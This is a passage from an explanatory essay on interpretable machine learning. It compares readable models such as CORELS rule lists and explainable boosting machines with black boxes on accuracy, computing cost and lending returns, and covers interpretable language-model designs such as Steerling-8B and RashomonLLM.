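3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

In tests on defendants left out of the training data, CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Both misjudged about one defendant in three, so the list, though readable, isn't accurate enough to justify detaining someone. But anyone who reads the list can see that it predicts re-arrest for a 19-year-old man with no earlier offences and not for a 40-year-old with three, and can object to that.

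A short list also gives people fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all questionnaires with 130 entries will contain an error. With the list's three facts, about 3% will. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because equivant, the company behind COMPAS, says that most of its questions don't affect the risk score.

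The comparison with COMPAS mainly shows that a secret model was no more accurate than a public one. It is weaker evidence about complexity than it looks because, as Rudin notes, COMPAS would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. Angelino and colleagues' lists were also as accurate as random forests, both on these data and on records of New York police stops, which is more relevant to the question of complexity.

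### Accuracy on tables of data

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. Rudin argues that simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well on such data once an analyst has prepared it properly.

Rudin also argues that interpretability can improve predictions after the first model is built. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark with fixed data does not measure this benefit. However, a team could use an interpretable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the cleaned data.

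*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding, from more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

The strongest readable models today are often *additive models*, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

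A reader can plot each curve and see, for example, how the predicted risk changes with income. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) learns these curves from many small trees, each of which uses one feature. It can also add terms for pairs of features, which improves the fit but makes the model harder to read, since 30 features form 435 pairs.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) did best overall at predicting numbers, although its advantage over symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was not statistically significant in a direct comparison. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBM had a slight lead and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. These results can help in choosing among interpretable models, but the study included no black boxes,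 so it did not measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model instead of a black box.

Several studies compare readable models with black boxes, but often not with the best ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small data sets, but adds that boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on tabular data. The readable network in *XNNTab* (2025), built with sparse autoencoders, beat other interpretable models on nearly all the paper's data sets and matched or fell slightly below XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method.

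Boosted trees are no longer the strongest models to compare an interpretable model with. Many of the leading methods are now tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance to make predictions for new tables. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that its own model came fourth on TabArena, a benchmark with 51 data sets, with an Elo rating of 1904. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), an untuned random forest is set at 1000, and a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win 91% of comparisons.

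Elo ratings measure how often a method wins but not by how much, so a large lead can come from many tiny wins. TabArena therefore also reports how far each method's error is above the best on each data set, as a percentage of the method's own error. In the original *TabArena* (2025) results, this gap averaged 6.4% for the leader, a tuned combination of neural networks, and 9.0% for CatBoost, a boosted-tree method run with default settings. The leader took almost 1,000 times as long to train as CatBoost. By late 2026, *TabAbax* (2026) listed a gap of 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular, one of the new foundation models.

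*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* includes baselines that let us compare readable models directly with strong black boxes. The measure is AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

| Task | Readable model | AUC | Black box | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which bank customers leave | sparse decision tree | 0.892 | TabPFN-3 | 0.901 |
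| Which bank customers leave | sparse decision tree | 0.892 | winner of a public competition | 0.906 |
| Which viewers click on a live stream | logistic regression | 0.798 | boosted trees | 0.821 |
| Which viewers click on a live stream | logistic regression | 0.798 | DCNv2, a network for predicting clicks | 0.833 |

The competition winner puts about 13% fewer pairs of customers in the wrong order than the tree, and DCNv2 puts about 17% fewer pairs of viewers in the wrong order than logistic regression. DCNv2's yes-or-no predictions are correct only 1.3 percentage points more often (76.1% against 74.8%). The comparison did not include an additive model, which might have narrowed these gaps.

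Rudin is therefore right that people shouldn't assume a large trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but a small one is common enough that someone has to measure it for each dataset. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce black-box models to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives too, which would show whether the extra accuracy is worth having.

### The search for a small model

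It can take much more computing to find the best small model than to train an ordinary one. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

This formula resembles the one for designing a surrogate, but it counts errors against actual outcomes instead of a black box's outputs. With λ = 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases.

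Trying every list would take far too long, since 200 candidate conditions can form about 304 billion ordered lists of five. CORELS avoids most of this work by rejecting many lists at once. If the best list so far has three rules and gets 33% of cases wrong, its score is 0.36. A partial list whose two rules already misclassify 35% of all cases must score at least 0.37 however it continues, so CORELS can reject every list that begins with those two rules.

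CORELS usually finds the best rule list within seconds, and takes up to about ten minutes to prove no better one exists. The proof covers only the training data and candidate conditions the algorithm was given. Angelino and colleagues designed it for problems with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, not for massive data sets.

Billa and colleagues found a similar drawback with decision trees. An algorithm that searches for optimal sparse trees took about 100 times as long to train as the ordinary method, which picks one question at a time. Its trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate on new data.

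This multiple is large, but the training times are short. Billa and colleagues allowed each final training run at most five minutes on one processor core, after up to 100 minutes of tuning. Kernel SHAP can take far longer to explain a black box's decisions, and every new applicant adds to the computing time, whereas a small tree needs no further computing to explain its decisions. Staff time may cost more than the search. Rudin acknowledges that building an interpretable model takes expertise in the subject, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it.

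### What a lender might pay

A small difference in accuracy can be worth a significant amount of money to a lender. In 2023, researchers estimated how much, using a trade-credit insurer's records on European companies. They trained models on data from 2019 and tested them on more than 40,000 credit exposures in each of the next three years. They then simulated lending €100 to every company that a model rated safe enough.

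The best black box earned about 15 to 20 basis points a year more than the best interpretable model. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so on €100 million of loans the difference would be €150,000 to €200,000 a year. This gap was generally wider for lenders willing to accept more risk. The black box's advantage over logistic regression and similar traditional models was about 25 to 30 basis points.

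Among the black boxes, only the neural network earned more than the best interpretable model, although it was among the worst at ranking companies by risk. XGBoost ranked them best, closely followed by EBM. A lender that picked its model by ranking performance, the usual statistical test, would have chosen XGBoost and earned no more than with an interpretable model. With the strictest lending threshold, an interpretable additive model earned the most.

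These returns depend on the simulation's assumptions, for example that borrowers accept whatever price the model sets and that a lender loses 45% of what it is owed after a default. All three test years fell during the pandemic. The researchers did find one way to make EBM easier to read without reducing its accuracy or returns. They forced 10 of its 35 curves to move only in the direction an expert would expect, so that higher retained earnings, for instance, could never raise a company's predicted risk.

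In a later study of consumer loans, *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025), interpretable models using ten features performed about as well as XGBoost using all of them, more than 80. The researchers chose the ten by training XGBoost on data from Lending Club, an American lender, and using SHAP to find the most important features. The SHAP values did not need to be faithful, because the researchers tested the final models directly. But they measured statistical performance, not profit, and XGBoost is easier to match than the newest tabular models.

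### Language models built to be read

No one can write a language model as a three-rule list, so researchers have tried to make parts of its computation readable. Madsen and colleagues did this in Steerling-8B for the last step before the output. The model's concept layer breaks down each candidate word's score exactly.

Suppose the word "refuse" has a score of 5, and the concept "credit risk" contributes 2 of it. Removing that concept at the last step lowers the score to exactly 3. The breakdown doesn't show why the model detected "credit risk" in the text, because the detection happens earlier, in an ordinary transformer with billions of parameters. The concept's number may also reflect things other than credit risk, and part of the score comes from components without a human label.

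The labels took a lot of work. Madsen and colleagues built a system called Atlas, which reduced hundreds of millions of free-form tags to about 33,000 concepts and used those concepts to annotate over a trillion tokens of text. The concept layer accounts for only about 4% of the model's parameters.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. This makes it easier to attribute the output to words in the prompt, because hiding a word is a natural way to represent its absence.

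Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of compute, and report that the layer caused a small performance penalty that did not change with scale. Trends from the small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss to within 0.11. That is a good forecast, but it isn't precise enough to rule out a penalty that matters, because inserting sparse autoencoders into existing models did damage about as large as this error.

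On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This shows that a partly interpretable model can be useful, but not how much of the gap comes from the concept layer rather than from shorter training or the diffusion design.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a model's inner connections readable. They trained small models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. For simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. People could follow some of these circuits connection by connection.

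Weight-sparse models need far more compute than a concept layer. They take about 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even in the small models, they explained only the circuits for selected tasks, leaving most of the network's behaviour unexplained.

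### Explanations that guide the prediction

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* goes further than Rudin and argues that explanations can make predictions more accurate. Its method, RashomonLLM, uses a language model in three roles:

1. An explainer reads labelled examples and writes rules in ordinary language.
2. A predictor receives the rules and new cases, and predicts the outcomes.
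3. A reviewer looks at the predictor's mistakes and revises the rules or the instructions for writing them.

The loop repeats until the errors stop falling. Each round also hides a random 20% of the features from the explainer so that it doesn't settle on one dominant pattern. By default, the method produces 50 explanations from differently worded prompts, and the final explanation includes only claims that appear in more than half of them.

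For live streams on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, the first rules predicted a click when a viewer often clicked on streams and had an expensive phone. The reviewer noticed that viewers' past behaviour mattered regardless of their phone, and removed the phone's price from the rule. Accuracy on a validation sample rose from 66.8% to 74.7% after this revision, and to 77.1% after two more.

These are the results for the three test domains:

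| Task | Measure | RashomonLLM | Best rival | Language model without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which bank customers leave | accuracy | 92.1% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Survival after a stem-cell transplant | RMSE in months (lower is better) | 19.8 | 20.4 | 21.3 |
| Which viewers click on a live stream | accuracy | 77.1% | 76.1% | 65.0% |

The 12-point gain over the plain language model on clicks overstates the value of the explanations, because the plain model also lacked repeated training. A fairer comparison kept the repeated training but replaced the explanations with irrelevant text of the same length. That version was 71.1% accurate, so the content of the explanations added six points.

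A true statement about the data can help a predictor. In a test with artificial credit scores, telling GPT-4o how the features determined the score reduced its typical error from 5.97 points to 0.81. Even a description with 10% noise reduced it to 3.36.

The paper also proves that a predictor's extra error, compared with the best possible model, is at most

2B × √(φ(d) / 2)

Here B is the largest possible loss, d is the distance between the explanation and the true pattern, and φ is a function that falls to zero as d does. This is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that a predictor with an explanation has a lower error than one without. The limit applies to a model that is optimal for the data the explanation implies, and a language model given a list of rules may not be optimal in that sense.

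The paper defines fidelity as closeness to the true patterns in the data, not to the model's own outputs, so this measure doesn't show whether the rules describe the predictor. When irrelevant text replaced the rules, the predictor was still right 71.1% of the time on data where guessing would score 50%. It can therefore use information in the cases that isn't in the written rules, and may also do so when it has the proper rules.

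Other tests show that the explanations identify features the predictor depends on. On the click data, removing one highly ranked feature reduced accuracy by 27.3 percentage points, a larger drop than with any other explanation method tested. But this doesn't show that the predictor combines the features in the way the rules describe. Someone could test that by applying the written rules without the language model and counting how often the results match its predictions.

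A CORELS list determines every prediction, but RashomonLLM's rules are instructions to a black box that may not follow them exactly, so RashomonLLM is not interpretable in the same sense. The rules seem to improve the black box's predictions, at a modest running cost of $0.004 per thousand, but the fidelity gap may remain.

### Rival models remain

A readable model has no fidelity gap, but other models may fit the data equally well. CORELS can prove that no rule list has a better score, but other lists may have the same score. If each of the lender's past applicants had both an income and savings or had neither, CORELS could certify either "approve anyone with an income" or "approve anyone with savings" as optimal. It would not select the lender's real two-out-of-three rule, because that rule takes three lines to write as a list and makes no fewer errors on those records.

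An applicant who reads the published list can see exactly why the lender refused the loan, but not that the lender would have approved it under another list that was just as accurate and simple.
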